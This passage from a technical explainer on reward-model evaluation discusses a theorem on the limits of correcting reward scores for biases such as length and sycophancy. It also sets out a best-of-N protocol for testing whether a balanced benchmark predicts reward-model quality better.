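These results all come from fixed benchmark answers, and the researchers say they have yet to test reward models used in interactive training. By Lamparth and colleagues' standard, DynaCF could be a success, a substitution or an overcorrection. ODIN's developers provide stronger evidence because they trained language models with their corrected reward and compared them at equal lengths. But a comparison of length and overall quality would not reveal a change in confidence or sycophancy.

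### What follows for dataset design

The theorem covers edits to a reward model's scores, so it bears on datasets only indirectly. Balancing a test set makes the benchmark score better evidence of judgement on those pairs, which is consistent with the theorem because no reward model is edited. Balancing training data does lead to a different reward model, but through new training instead of an edit to the old scores. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limit to apply to changes in training data, but they have not proved it.

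Benchmark scores can still be useful for prediction. The theorem shows that identical scores can precede different outcomes, but not how often they do, and results from 113 reward models suggest that scores can predict best-of-N selection well. The theorem also implies that expanding a benchmark can't establish what a language model will write after training. Adding a sycophancy subset to a length subset, or moving from two answers per prompt to four, only provides more information about the benchmark's own answers.

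A builder can test whether balancing made a benchmark more useful:

1. Have two language models from different lines write 16 answers each to new prompts that a checker can mark.
2. Let a varied set of reward models pick their favourites, and record how often the picks are correct. Also compare the picks' length, confidence and sycophancy with the average of the 16 answers.
3. Score the same reward models on the benchmark before and after balancing, and correlate both sets of scores with the share of correct picks.

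If the balanced version of the benchmark predicts the best-of-N picks less well, balancing may have removed something relevant to quality or left too few pairs. The comparison needs many reward models. Even with 30, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.88, so only a large difference between the two versions would be convincing. Best-of-N tests can't replace training, so a builder who recommends the benchmark for reinforcement learning should add short training runs with a few reward models whose scores are far apart.
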